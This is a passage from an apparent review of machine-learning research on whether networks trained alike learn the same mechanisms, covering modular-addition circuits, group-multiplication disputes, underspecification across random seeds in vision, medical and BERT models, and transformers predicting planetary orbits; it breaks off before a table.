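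They prove that the number of frequencies this requires grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. By their formula, with a modulus of 59, five randomly chosen frequencies are enough for at least a 90 per cent chance that the right answer leads every wrong one by a tenth of the maximum score. A modulus of 5,900 would require nine. In the clock, pizza and plain networks they trained, the number of frequencies also rose logarithmically with the modulus.

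McCracken and colleagues found more direct evidence by fitting simple waves to the neurons of networks with one to four layers, then replacing the neurons with those waves. Across a wide range of settings, accuracy did not fall. When the modulus was 66, which is not prime, networks tended to use frequencies that give exact cosets. However, the deeper layers of transformers needed a more complicated kind of wave. One-layer networks without learned embeddings also differed, using every possible frequency instead of a handful, and the researchers don't know why.

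They also accept that the pizza and clock circuits can be very different. They compare the circuits to compiled programs for breadth-first search, a standard way of exploring a network of connections. Programmers can write the search with different data structures, so the compiled programs can differ even though the algorithm is the same.

In a follow-up, *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) argue that the circuits do not differ. They examined a clock network and a pizza network that Zhong and colleagues had published. In each, they took all the first-layer neurons with the same frequency and looked at their inputs together. In both networks, the 3,481 questions formed a flat disc, the shape that adding the embeddings produces. Angle addition would have produced a ring. Neurons in both networks also responded most strongly when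 the two numbers were close together, which Zhong and colleagues had treated as a mark of the pizza. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found similar results in hundreds of newly trained networks and conclude that the clock does not arise naturally.

This is strong evidence that the two types of network begin their computation in the same way. The differences in output that Zhong and colleagues measured could still arise from how later steps use the disc. A fourth architecture, which receives the two embeddings side by side instead of added together, also learned a different shape, a torus (the surface of a ring doughnut) that keeps the two circles separate. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues count the torus and the disc as the same family because flattening the torus in a certain way gives the disc. But flattening loses information, because opposite pairs that are separate on the torus all land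 at the centre of the disc.

Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking Can Be Steered*, also gave their networks the two numbers side by side. Across many training methods, every network that first memorised its examples and then learned the general rule added angles on circles, with no sign of the pizza method. This fits the torus result and suggests that how the inputs enter the network strongly affects the method it learns.

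*A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) reports that circles also appear in large language models, even for ordinary addition. These models also have a circle of twelve positions for the months. Yet Meta's Llama-3.1-8B answers "What month is six months after August?" with the same base-10 mechanism it uses for ordinary sums. So finding a circle in a network does not show that the network adds by going around it.

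### The dispute over group multiplication

A similar dispute concerns a harder task, combining rearrangements of five objects. There are 120 such rearrangements. The network receives two of them and has to output the single rearrangement that has the same effect as doing one after the other. Mathematicians call a set of operations that combine in this way a group, and modular addition is a simpler example.

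In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) proposed a general algorithm for such tasks. Each shuffle can be written as a matrix (a square table of numbers) so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix of the combined shuffle. Shuffles of five objects have several basic matrix forms. The simplest, the sign, is +1 if the shuffle takes an even number of swaps and −1 if it takes an odd number. Another, the standard form, uses 4 × 4 matrices. In the algorithm, the network looks up the matrices of its two inputs, multiplies them, and compares the product with the matrix of every candidate answer. The clock is a special case in which the matrices are rotations.

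Chughtai and colleagues found evidence of this algorithm in all the networks they examined. Across 50 seeds, most networks learned the sign and standard forms, but some learned others instead or as well, and the number of forms and the order in which they appeared also varied. The researchers call this weak universality, meaning that the networks share a general principle but implement it with different circuits.

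Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, repeated the experiment with the same architecture and task and reached a different conclusion. Apart from the sign, which every network used, they found no evidence that the networks multiplied matrices. Instead, almost every neuron responded nearly the same way to all shuffles in the same coset. A coset here is a set of shuffles that, for example, all send a certain object to the same place. A typical neuron fires only if the combined shuffle does *not* put a certain object in a certain place. Five objects and five places give 25 such facts, which are enough to identify any shuffle.

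Stander and colleagues also showed that most of the evidence for matrix multiplication fits their coset account equally well. For example, the networks' scores match the matrix formula partly because the number of cosets that two shuffles share correlates with that formula. To distinguish between the two accounts, they replaced each neuron's usual response, which turns negative values into 0, with the absolute value. Accuracy stayed at 100 per cent and the loss fell, which the coset account predicts and the matrix account does not.

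Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found that Chughtai and colleagues and Stander and colleagues had each described part of a larger structure. The networks do use matrices, but these matrices rearrange a small set of vectors among themselves. A neuron that follows this pattern has the properties that both groups had noticed. The new account also explained why the standard form is so common, since its smallest complete circuit needs 25 neurons, compared with 100 for another form with matrices of the same size.

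Wu and colleagues also set a stricter test for explanations. A correct explanation should let a computer prove that the network is accurate without trying all 14,400 questions. They trained 100 networks to almost perfect accuracy, varying only the random starting point. The computer could not use the coset explanation to guarantee an accuracy above 0 per cent for any network. With their own explanation, it guaranteed at least 95 per cent for 45 of the networks, in about a third of the time needed to check every question. It could guarantee nothing for roughly half the networks, and in many of these the researchers could see where the network departed from the explanation, for instance because it lacked part of the circuit.

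A failed proof is weak evidence against an explanation, because the proof method may fail even when the explanation is right. But the visible departures show that, in this task, changing only the starting point can change the computation in ways that accuracy does not reflect. A wrong explanation can also easily pass other tests. When Wu and colleagues repeated the interventions of Stander and colleagues on a network that could not have been using the coset method as described, they found effects in the same direction as before.

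### The same at which level?

Much of the disagreement is about how finely to describe a network. If a description covers only inputs and outputs, all networks that add correctly are the same. They are still largely the same if the description adds that they combine evidence from several circles. A description that includes how the network combines the two numbers distinguishes the disc from the torus, and one that lists frequencies or matrix forms distinguishes most networks trained from different seeds. *Same Function, Different Mechanism* (2026) makes the related point that networks with equal predictions can differ in which changes to their parts they can undergo, and that a claim about mechanism can be measured only once someone specifies those changes.

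The right level of description depends on what one wants to know. If only the answers to modular addition matter, the method makes no difference, because researchers can check every possible question. The method can matter once the network or its task changes. Sager and colleagues altered training so that every neuron in a layer received an equally strong learning signal. The algorithm stayed the same, but the network spread it over the equivalent of 254 of the layer's 256 neurons instead of 154, and test accuracy fell from 99.8 to 97.6 per cent. The spread-out networks were more robust when the researchers deleted neurons, while the concentrated ones learned subtraction about twice as fast. Knowing the algorithm alone would not be enough to predict these effects. For causal questions, the description has to include the intermediate steps, such as treatment in the pneumonia example, because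 models with and without that step can make identical predictions.

### Testing for sameness without knowing the algorithm

In all these disputes, researchers had to work out each algorithm by hand before they could compare networks. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, try to avoid this. They define two explanations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. Their test, Congruity, approximates this definition in three steps:

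1. Find the parts of each network that do not affect its performance on the task, and alter them to produce variants. The variants should all use the same algorithm as the original.
2. Measure how well a linear formula can convert the representations of one network into those of another. Do this for a network and its own variant, and for the network and its rival.
3. Count how often the variant is at least as close as the rival. If the two networks use the same algorithm, this should happen about half the time, which gives a score near 1. If the variant is always closer, the score is 0.

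To check the test, Sun and Toneva wrote six programs that decide whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list first and two count. They turned each program into 100 different transformers, all at least 96 per cent accurate. Networks built from the same program got high scores. The sorting programs averaged 0.43 when compared with each other but only 0.01 when compared with the counting programs, so the score also seems to reflect degrees of similarity.

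They then tried the test on two families of language models, GPT-2 and Pythia, using sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to", where the right next word is "Mary". Average scores were 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. This agrees with earlier studies that traced the circuits by hand, although two of the smaller Pythia models were unexpectedly similar to GPT-2 models.

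The test still depends on the level of detail chosen for the explanation. Sun and Toneva show that if an explanation treats the whole network as a single step, every network with the same outputs implements it, and if it specifies every detail, only one set of weights does. The test also requires knowing which parts of a network are irrelevant to the task, and it uses a similarity score, so it can miss differences that don't affect the score. The best evidence for the test comes from the six programs, where the right answer was known in advance. For the language models, the only check was agreement with earlier explanations, and the group-multiplication dispute shows that such explanations may need revising.

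## Why does a good test score not settle which features a model relies on?

Outside small tasks such as modular addition, researchers rarely know which algorithm a network has learned, and they usually judge the network by its score on a held-out test. If two features almost always occur together in the data, a network can get the same score by relying on either one or both.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many models that all score close to the best possible on held-out data. Nothing in the procedure favours one of these models over another, so incidental details such as the random seed determine which one it returns. This matters because the models often behave differently on other data.

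### An example with two weights

Suppose an outcome always equals its cause, x₁, and a proxy, x₂, equals x₁ in every training example. On these examples, the model w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ outputs (w₁ + w₂)x₁, which is correct whenever w₁ + w₂ = 1. The weights (1, 0) rely only on the cause and the weights (0, 1) only on the proxy, yet both fit the training data equally well.

The starting weights determine which solution gradient descent reaches. The squared error on an example is (w₁ + w₂ − 1)²x₁², so a small increase in w₁ changes the error as much as the same increase in w₂. Every step therefore changes both weights by the same amount, and w₁ − w₂ stays constant. Starting weights of (0.9, −0.3) sum to 0.6, so each weight has to rise by 0.2 to bring the sum to 1, and training ends at (1.1, −0.1). Starting weights of (−0.2, 0.8) also sum to 0.6, but training ends at (0, 1).

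Both models fit the training data perfectly and would get a perfect score on any held-out test from the same source. If someone intervenes and sets x₁ to 1 and x₂ to 0, the true outcome is 1, but the first model predicts 1.1 and the second predicts 0. More training examples with x₁ = x₂ would not rule out either model, but a single example with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0 would rule out both, because only the weights (1, 0) fit both that example and the rest of the data.

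Real features are rarely identical, but some genetic variants are so strongly correlated that it is hard to tell which of them affects a trait. Geneticists often group such variants and keep one from each group. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 linear models to predict pressure inside the eye, each with a different choice of variants from the groups. The models did about equally well on held-out British participants in the UK Biobank, a large medical database. Their performance varied far more on other participants, and the rank correlation between the models' scores on the two sets of participants was only 0.135. Anyone can read the weights of a linear model, so underspecification does not depend on opacity, although opacity makes it harder to notice.

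Even when the form of a model is exactly right, different parameter values can fit the data equally well and give different forecasts. In a standard model of an epidemic, infections grow at first at the rate β − 1/D, where β is the rate of transmission and D is how long a person stays infectious. The growth rate is 0.2 per day both when β = 0.3 per day and D = 10 days and when β = 0.7 per day and D = 2 days. The two versions fit the early weeks equally well, but about 30 per cent of the population is infected at the peak in the first, and about 4.5 per cent in the second. When D'Amour and colleagues fitted such a model by gradient descent, the forecast depended on the starting value of D. Epidemiologists solve this problem with outside evidence, such as observations of how long patients stay infectious.

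In *Predicting is not Understanding*, Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022) define an architecture's degree of underspecification as the share of its possible models that fit both the training and the held-out data but give different predictions on data from elsewhere. They argue that the held-out score therefore cannot show which model will do best elsewhere without further assumptions. They also trained three models to answer questions about pictures, using a penalty to push them towards different features. The models gave the same answers on most of the training and validation data but relied on different parts of the pictures.

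### When the data favour the shortcut

In the two-weight example, the model that uses the cause scores as well as any other, but in other cases such a model would score worse. D'Amour and colleagues mention a skin lesion classifier that relied heavily on the surgical ink doctors had drawn around lesions they judged cancerous. A doctor's judgement may draw on information that is not in the photograph, so a model that ignored the ink would be less accurate on the training data. D'Amour and colleagues call this kind of reliance a structural failure and expect identically trained models to share it.

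For example, a pneumonia model gave patients with asthma a lower risk because hospitals had treated them more aggressively. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) traces the discovery of this error to a mid-1990s project in the United States that compared methods for deciding which pneumonia patients to admit to hospital. Neural networks were the most accurate, but researchers found the error in the readable rules produced by a less accurate system.

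Logistic regression, a simple weighted sum of features, learned the same pattern, as did the additive model that Caruana and colleagues trained about twenty years later on records of 14,199 patients. These methods have little in common except the data, so the data are the likely source of the error. Nobody could read the neural networks, but the project's researchers were sure that the networks had learned the pattern too. The researchers knew several ways to remove it, but they rejected the networks because there might be similar patterns they did not know about, such as one that would arise if pregnant women also received more aggressive care.

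Retraining with a new seed would not have helped that hospital, since every model that fit its records well would have contained the error. When the training procedure is underspecified, a new seed may well give a better model, but the held-out score cannot be used to tell which seeds do.

### How stress tests separate the two cases

To find out which feature a model relies on, researchers need inputs on which the features disagree. D'Amour and colleagues describe three types of stress test:

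- A stratified evaluation divides ordinary test data into groups, such as patients with different skin types, and compares accuracy between them.
- A shifted evaluation measures average accuracy on data that differ from the training data in a particular way, such as photographs from a new camera.
- A contrastive evaluation changes one thing about an input and records what happens to the output. For example, a language model can rate how similar "a doctor is walking" is to "a man is walking" and then to "a woman is walking".

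The contrastive type is closest to an intervention in Woodward's sense, because it can show that one input feature causes a change in the output. It does not show whether that feature causes anything outside the model.

Underspecification shows up on a stress test when some models pass and others fail, so a bad result alone is not enough to show it. *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026) tested five classifiers for chronic kidney disease that had separated sick from healthy patients perfectly on a standard benchmark. All five failed on hospital records with a different proportion of sick patients and some measurements missing. The hospital sample had only 100 patients, but a failure shared by all the models points to the change in the data rather than to underspecification.

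D'Amour and colleagues trained many copies of each model, changing little more than the random seed. They checked that the copies had nearly equal held-out scores, then looked for variation in their stress test results. They counted this variation as evidence only if it was large, hard to predict from the held-out score, and too systematic to be sampling noise.

### Results in vision and medicine

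Their largest experiment used ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, from scratch. They also made 30 copies of BiT, a larger network, by fine-tuning (training an already trained network further on a specific task). The stress tests were ObjectNet, which shows everyday objects in unusual positions and settings, and corrupted versions of the ImageNet test photographs. The table gives average accuracy in per cent, with the standard deviation between copies in brackets.

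| Test | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 75.9 (0.1) | 86.2 (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7 (2.4) | 55.5 (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1 (0.8) | 46.2 (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0 (0.7) | 51.5 (0.8) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7 (0.3) | 72.3 (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9 (0.2) | 52.0 (0.5) |

The copies of ResNet-50 varied about twenty times as much on pixelated photographs as on ordinary ones. The copies that did best on ordinary photographs were not reliably the best on corrupted ones. BiT was far more accurate on every test, but its copies still differed, and they differed more than ResNet-50's when the contrast was altered. The results for brightness and ObjectNet were much less striking, so how much the seed matters evidently depends on what the stress test changes.

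The medical imaging results support the same conclusion, but the evidence is weaker. Ten copies of a classifier for diabetic eye disease differed only in the random seed used for fine-tuning. Their performance varied more on images from a type of camera absent from training than on the standard test, and chance is an unlikely explanation (p = 0.007), even though there were only 287 such images. Two copies gave almost equally reliable probabilities for the four familiar cameras, but the reliability of their probabilities clearly differed for the new camera. In a similar experiment with skin conditions, accuracy on some skin types varied more between copies than overall accuracy did. Only one of the four skin types showed more variation than noise would easily explain (p = 0.03), and with four tests, at least one such result would occur by chance about one time in nine.

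The experiment with health records is more informative about causes. The model predicts acute kidney injury up to 48 hours ahead, from the records of 703,782 patients of the US Department of Veterans Affairs. D'Amour and colleagues trained 15 versions, using five random seeds for each of three variants of the architecture. On the held-out test, the versions scored between 34.6 and 36.6 on a scale that reflects both how many cases a model detects and how many of its alarms are correct.

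Doctors diagnose kidney injury from the level of creatinine in the blood. Most patients have their creatinine measured in the morning as part of a routine set of tests, while staff may test patients they are worried about at other times and with a shorter set. The time and choice of tests therefore carry information about risk, but much of that information comes from how the hospital works and would change if its routine did.

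The researchers shifted the times in the test records and removed blood tests that were not directly relevant to the diagnosis. Scores fell, and the gaps between models widened. One model reacted far more strongly than another that differed only in its random seed, and most of the two models' flipped decisions were at different points in the patients' records. These changes do not perfectly isolate the effect of hospital routine, because kidney function also varies over the day. But in a preliminary test, a model trained without any time stamps did equally well on held-out data, so a model did not need this shortcut to score well.

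### One hundred copies of BERT

The most extreme variation comes from an experiment on language. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT, a language model from Google, on a collection of sentence pairs called MNLI. The model has to classify whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither. All the copies started from the same pre-trained BERT and differed only in the order of the examples and the starting weights of the small classifier on top.

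The 100 copies performed almost identically on the usual kind of test. On held-out MNLI pairs, each scored between 83.6 and 84.8 per cent. On average, two copies gave the same answer to 93 per cent of the pairs, and for 526 of the 9,815 pairs, all 100 copies gave the wrong answer.

The researchers then used HANS, which tests for reliance on shortcuts that work well on MNLI. One such shortcut is to answer that the first sentence implies the second whenever the first contains every word in the second. This gives the wrong answer for "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor". On pairs like these, with subject and object swapped, accuracy ranged from 0 to 66 per cent and averaged 19 per cent. When the first sentence contained a phrase such as "the judge behind the manager", accuracy ranged from 4 to 76 per cent.

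Every copy scored at least 93 per cent on pairs with the same overlap of words where the first sentence does imply the second, so the better copies were not simply more likely to answer "no". But guessing would give 50 per cent on HANS, so even the best copies handled swapped sentences only slightly better than chance. None had fully learned the grammar, and they differed in how heavily they relied on the shortcut.

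All the copies also failed on some of the same kinds of HANS examples. On pairs such as "The senators were helped by the managers" and "The senators helped the managers", no copy scored above 4 per cent. McCoy and colleagues used the same pre-trained BERT and the same MNLI examples for every copy, so either could have caused these shared failures.

In *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022) compared the weights of the same 100 models. Like Kwok and colleagues, they measured the loss along the straight line between two models' weights, here using ordinary MNLI sentence pairs. The loss stayed low when both models did well on HANS or both did badly, but rose when one did well and the other badly. The models therefore fall into two groups, which the researchers call basins. Models in the larger basin tend to use rules that require some sensitivity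 to sentence structure, while those in the smaller one treat a sentence more like an unordered set of words.

Longer training would probably not have moved the models out of the worse basin. Juneja and colleagues tracked models as they were fine-tuned on a second task, recognising when two questions mean the same thing. Models near the boundary between the basins sometimes moved to the better one, but those near the centre of either basin moved further into it. A later paper, *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), describes grouping models by basin and grouping them by HANS score as essentially equivalent. That is a little too strong, because Juneja and colleagues found a continuous relationship, with models near the boundary behaving partly like those on the other side.

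They also report that scores on ordinary MNLI pairs differed significantly between the two basins, so the held-out test was not completely uninformative. But all 100 scores lie within 1.2 percentage points, and such a gap would be hard to interpret with only one or two models to compare. D'Amour and colleagues repeated the experiment with a larger BERT, pre-training it five times and fine-tuning each version 20 times. They found almost no relationship between MNLI and HANS scores, with a rank correlation of 0.07. The pre-training and fine-tuning seeds both mattered. Scores on different stress tests were also mostly unrelated, so a model that passes one may still fail another.

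The same 5 × 20 design showed that models with nearly equal accuracy can differ widely in how strongly they reflect a social stereotype. The task was to work out whom a pronoun refers to, and all 100 models got between 96.0 and 96.5 per cent right. In sentences where the grammar determines the answer, the researchers measured how much a model's preference depended on the match between the pronoun's gender and a profession. They then correlated this with the real share of women in each profession. The correlation ranged from 0.26 to 0.51 across the models, nearly as wide a range as earlier work had found between different types of model.

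### Newer work on language models

Experiments from 2025 and 2026 confirm that the random seed sometimes decides which of two rules a model learns. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) trained small language models to turn statements into questions. Given "The dog that has barked can swim", a model that follows sentence structure moves "can" to the front, while a model that goes by word order moves the first auxiliary verb, "has". Many training sentences fit both rules.

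With 80 seeds for each mixture of training sentences, the models' accuracy on sentences that separate the rules often clustered near 0 or 100 per cent. In those cases, few models scored close to the average. With one mixture, three-layer models all scored around 70 per cent, while most six-layer models scored 100 per cent and some scored 0. The larger models were more likely to apply one rule consistently, and a few applied the wrong one.

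Other studies found much less variation. *From Parallels to Divergence* (2026) compared models trained with three seeds on a range of grammatical constructions and found stable results overall. Results varied mostly on constructions that the models had learned poorly, with average accuracy around 75 per cent. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) measured how much models with different seeds differ in their next-word probabilities. The models first became more alike and then diverged sharply. All but the smallest then slowly converged again, and larger models did so faster. The models also differed less on common words than on rare ones. Scale therefore seems to reduce variation on typical text, and the remaining disagreement is greatest where training examples are scarce.

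Changing the random seed can change a model's accuracy while barely affecting its style. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) fine-tuned a model with 35 billion weights to reason in Greek. Across three seeds, accuracy varied by 7.7 percentage points, more than any change to the data or the training method had produced. Yet the models always reasoned in Greek, and their average reasoning length stayed between 132 and 152 words. Three seeds are enough to show that this can happen, but they give only a rough idea of the spread.

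Variation also affects models that developers use to train other models. A reward model scores a language model's answers, and developers then train the language model to get high scores. In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025), ten reward models trained in the same way on the same data often gave the same answer quite different scores. At most part of this difference came from some models scoring every answer higher than others did, which would be harmless.

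### Is the variation harmless?

In *On the Variance of Neural Network Training*, Jordan (2024) argues that much of the variation between training runs comes from the limited size of test sets. An early version, titled *Calibrated Chaos*, described the variation as harmless. Jordan trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10 60,000 times with different seeds. The average accuracy was 94.4 per cent, and the best run beat the worst by 1.4 percentage points. Jordan split the 10,000 test images into two halves and found that the quarter of the networks that did best on the first half were only 0.02 points better than average on the second, so their seeds had happened to suit those particular images without producing better networks.

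The explanation is that networks make mistakes on different images, almost as if each network tossed a separate weighted coin for each image. Over 10,000 images, the tosses don't quite average out. Jordan estimates the real variance between networks by subtracting what the coin tosses alone would produce:

real variance ≈ variance of test accuracy − (1/n²) × Σ εᵢ(1 − εᵢ)

Here n is the number of test images and εᵢ is the proportion of runs that get image i wrong. This reduces the standard deviation from 0.15 to 0.03 percentage points for CIFAR-10, and from 0.12 to 0.03 for 1,000 networks trained on ImageNet.

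The correction matters when interpreting reports of large seed effects. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) fine-tuned language models with five seeds and found a variance of 12.8 on one task, a standard deviation of about 3.6 points. For tasks with two possible answers, Jordan derives a simpler formula: the variance from chance alone is the error rate divided by twice the number of test questions. With 100 questions and an error rate of 30 per cent, the standard deviation is 3.9 points. On a test that small, a spread of 3.6 points would not show that any model was better than another.

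Some procedures are unstable even after the correction. Jordan fine-tuned two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each to recognise paraphrases. The correction reduced the standard deviation from 0.80 to 0.21 points for the smaller model, but only from 2.24 to 2.08 for the larger one, so the larger model's runs did differ in quality.

For ordinary image classifiers, though, Jordan makes a convincing case that runs are almost equally accurate on the distribution they were trained on. This is what underspecification predicts, since it concerns models with equal held-out scores. Jordan also tested the same 1,000 networks on three collections of images that differ from ImageNet. The real standard deviation in accuracy between networks was 0.18, 0.18 and 0.26 percentage points. The highest figure was for sketches, where the variance was 58 times as large as on ordinary photographs. Jordan calls variation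 between runs harmless, but accepts that this claim does not cover such data.

But the figure of 58 makes the effect sound bigger than it is, because variance is the square of the standard deviation. The standard deviation was only about eight times as large, and was still only a quarter of a percentage point. Someone who cared only about average accuracy on sketches could use almost any of the 1,000 networks.

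The variation that D'Amour and colleagues found on pixelated photographs is too large to come from independent mistakes alone. The ImageNet test set has 50,000 images, so such mistakes could produce a standard deviation of at most 0.18 points, but the team measured 2.4. The range of 0 to 66 per cent on swapped sentences is larger still. This contrast probably arises because a collection of sketches or unusual photographs differs from the training data in many ways at once, so a network's strengths and weaknesses partly cancel out. A test that targets one feature allows less of this cancellation. Jordan's results fit this explanation, because networks that did well on sketches were no more likely than others to do well on ObjectNet.

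Models with the same average accuracy can also give different individual answers, even on familiar data. In one of Jordan's experiments, two CIFAR-10 networks with different seeds disagreed on about 5 per cent of the test images, close to the proportion that a typical network gets wrong. The Pythia models of van der Wal and colleagues also had stable accuracy but only moderate agreement on individual questions. Such disagreement can matter to a patient who depends on a single prediction, though it makes little difference to someone sorting a million photographs.

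*Diagnostics for Individual-Level Prediction Instability in Machine Learning for Healthcare* (2026) measures how often a patient's treatment recommendation changes when researchers retrain a model. Networks that performed equally well overall and differed only in their random seed could give the same patient different risk estimates and treatment recommendations. For flexible models, changing the seed caused about as much instability as drawing a new sample of training patients. *The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals* (2025) also varied the modelling methods and the training population, and compared 59,400 models' estimates of each patient's risk of ovarian cancer.

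Doctors can sometimes see that a model has learned something implausible. In *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning*, Vallon, Overman and colleagues (2025) used the records of 85,432 men treated for prostate cancer to predict who would be alive ten years later. Clinicians expect that, all else equal, a later stage of cancer never improves the chance of survival. A neural network and a model built from decision trees both violated this expectation, and they differed in how predicted survival changed with stage, even though they were trained on the same data. Vallon and colleagues then asked clinicians which features should only raise or only lower the chance of survival, and built the answers into the tree model as constraints. Its predictions were as accurate as before, so the implausible pattern was not necessary for that accuracy.

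## Which training choices decide whether a model learns the underlying law?

Planetary orbits make a better test case than kidney injury, because physicists have known the law behind orbits since the seventeenth century, while nobody has a complete theory of kidney injury to check a hospital's network against. Researchers can simulate millions of orbits, train a network to predict them, and then check whether it has learned the law or some other method that gives the same predictions.

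### Two ways to continue an orbit

Johannes Kepler described how each planet follows an ellipse with the sun at one focus and speeds up as it gets closer to the sun. Anyone who knows enough of a planet's past positions can fit an ellipse to them and predict where the planet will go next. Isaac Newton explained the motion by a force from the sun that constantly bends the planet's path. The force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them.

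If the time step Δt is short, Newton's method needs only the last two positions:

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × Δt²

The first two terms continue the motion in a straight line, and the last adds the sun's pull. For example, a planet might circle the sun at radius 1, in units where the acceleration at that distance is 1, with Δt = 0.2. If the planet has just moved from (0.980, −0.199) to (1, 0), its acceleration is (−1, 0) and the formula gives (0.980, 0.199) as its next position. Kepler's method gives the same answer to three decimal places, because the past positions all lie on the circle, each 0.2 radians after the last.

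For a single planet and star, Newton's law implies Kepler's ellipses, so you cannot tell from a record of undisturbed orbits whether a network uses Newton's law or fits an ellipse. The two methods differ after an intervention, such as a collision that knocks the planet onto a new path. Newton's method is accurate again once the last two positions both come from after the collision, but an ellipse fitted to the whole history mixes the old orbit with the new one. Only Newton's method includes the force through which the star affects the planet.

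### A network that predicts orbits but not forces

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) simulated ten million solar systems, each with a star and one to ten planets. They varied the masses and the size and shape of the orbits, left out the small pull between planets, and recorded positions every week in half of the systems and every six months in the rest. Transformers usually process text as tokens from a fixed vocabulary, so the researchers turned positions into tokens by dividing each coordinate, from −50 to 50 times the Earth's distance from the sun, into 7,000 bins. They trained a transformer with 109 million weights to predict the next position. On new solar systems, its mean squared error 100 steps ahead was about a thousand times smaller than the error from assuming the planet doesn't move.

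To find out whether this network had learned Newton's mechanics, the researchers looked at how it learns new tasks. A small set of examples is compatible with many rules, and a learning system settles on some of them more readily than others. This tendency is its inductive bias. A network that has learned Newton's mechanics should tend towards rules based on the quantities in that theory. The inductive-bias probe tests for this in five steps:

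1. Describe each moment of an orbit by its Newtonian state, meaning the masses, the relative position and the relative velocity.
2. Make 100 small datasets of 100 examples each. Within a dataset, every answer is the same simple function of the state, but each dataset has its own function.
3. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the network on each dataset, and use all 100 copies to predict answers for the same new inputs.
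4. For each pair of new inputs, calculate how far apart the two predictions are, on average over the copies. A small difference means that the copies treat the two inputs alike.
5. Repeat the procedure with an "oracle", a simple model that receives the state itself, and check whether the network treats the same pairs alike as the oracle does.

The network often gave similar predictions for orbits in very different states and different predictions for orbits in nearly the same state.

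Vafa and colleagues also fine-tuned the network to predict the force on the planets of our solar system. They gave it the true force at 1 per cent of the positions, and it predicted the rest poorly. In a larger test, they fine-tuned it to predict the strength of the force in thousands of simulated systems. They then took five random samples of its predictions and applied symbolic regression, a computer search for a short formula that fits a set of numbers. The search returned a different formula for each sample, including F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)) and F ∝ sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁). None resembled Newton's law, and three did not contain the distance. When they replaced the network with an oracle, the same search found Newton's law every time.

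The researchers conclude that the network learned piecemeal heuristics instead of one compact law, and that it extrapolates as if it used a different law for each sample. The evidence for different laws is weak. All five samples were random draws from the same test set, and one fine-tuned network made all the predictions. If no short formula fits those predictions well, the search can easily return a different bad formula for each sample, even if the network does the same thing every time. But the test does show that the predicted forces do not follow Newton's law. A second network, trained only on pairs of bodies with similar masses, did no better.

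An experiment with the board game Othello suggests why a network might learn less than the full theory. Vafa and colleagues trained several types of network on the moves of millions of games, and the networks' top predictions were legal moves more than 99 per cent of the time. Yet the networks tended to treat two different boards alike if the same moves were legal on both. When the researchers fine-tuned a network to reconstruct the board, the result often had some pieces wrong but allowed the same legal moves as the real board. Training on the next move rewards a network only for distinctions that affect that move. Similarly, a network trained only to predict a planet's next position does not need to learn the force if it can predict the position another way.

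### Three changes to the network and its training

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) identifies the division of the coordinates into bins as one cause of this failure. Each bin starts training with a random embedding, so the network has to learn from the data that bin 3,500 lies next to bin 3,501. In the trained network that Vafa and colleagues had published, the researchers looked for a direction in the embeddings along which the bins line up in the right order. The fit had an R² of about 0.86 for both coordinates, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. The positions recovered this way showed the broad layout of space but not the detail, and the points of a circular orbit turned into four blurred clouds. A network without accurate positions can hardly calculate accurate distances, let alone a force that depends on them. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that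 the network could also store the positions in a more complicated form that this method would miss.

In smaller experiments, with a point that swings back and forth along a line, they found that the quality of the map depends on the number of bins V and the number of training tokens D:

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 × V^1.33 / D^1.15

Doubling the number of bins multiplies the error by about 2.5, and doubling the data divides it by about 2.2. Larger embeddings helped only up to about eight values per bin. The formula behind these figures does not hold at large scale. It would give an almost perfect map for the 7,000 bins and 20 billion tokens that Vafa and colleagues used. Liu and colleagues also found that the benefit of more data levels off, and that fewer bins helped much more.

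A network can read and output coordinates as ordinary numbers, without bins. Vafa and colleagues had tried this and got worse predictions. Each predicted position becomes part of the input for the next prediction, so small errors grow, and in the later experiments the simulated planet often fell into the sun or flew off to infinity. Bins limit the growth of errors by rounding every prediction to one of a fixed set of values. Liu and colleagues solved the problem by adding random noise to the past positions during training while keeping the true next position as the target, so the network learned to correct for inaccurate input. A moderate amount of noise worked best, and made networks without bins more accurate than the best networks with bins, regardless of the amount of training data. When no noise was added, networks with bins could be more accurate if data were plentiful, which fits the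 earlier result.

These changes improved the predictions, but the network still did not use Newton's method. Whether it did depended on the context length, the number of past positions available for each prediction. The researchers trained linear probes on the network's activity to read the force and the geometry of the ellipse (its length, its width, and a vector that gives its orientation and how stretched it is). The table gives the approximate R² in the layer where each probe did best.

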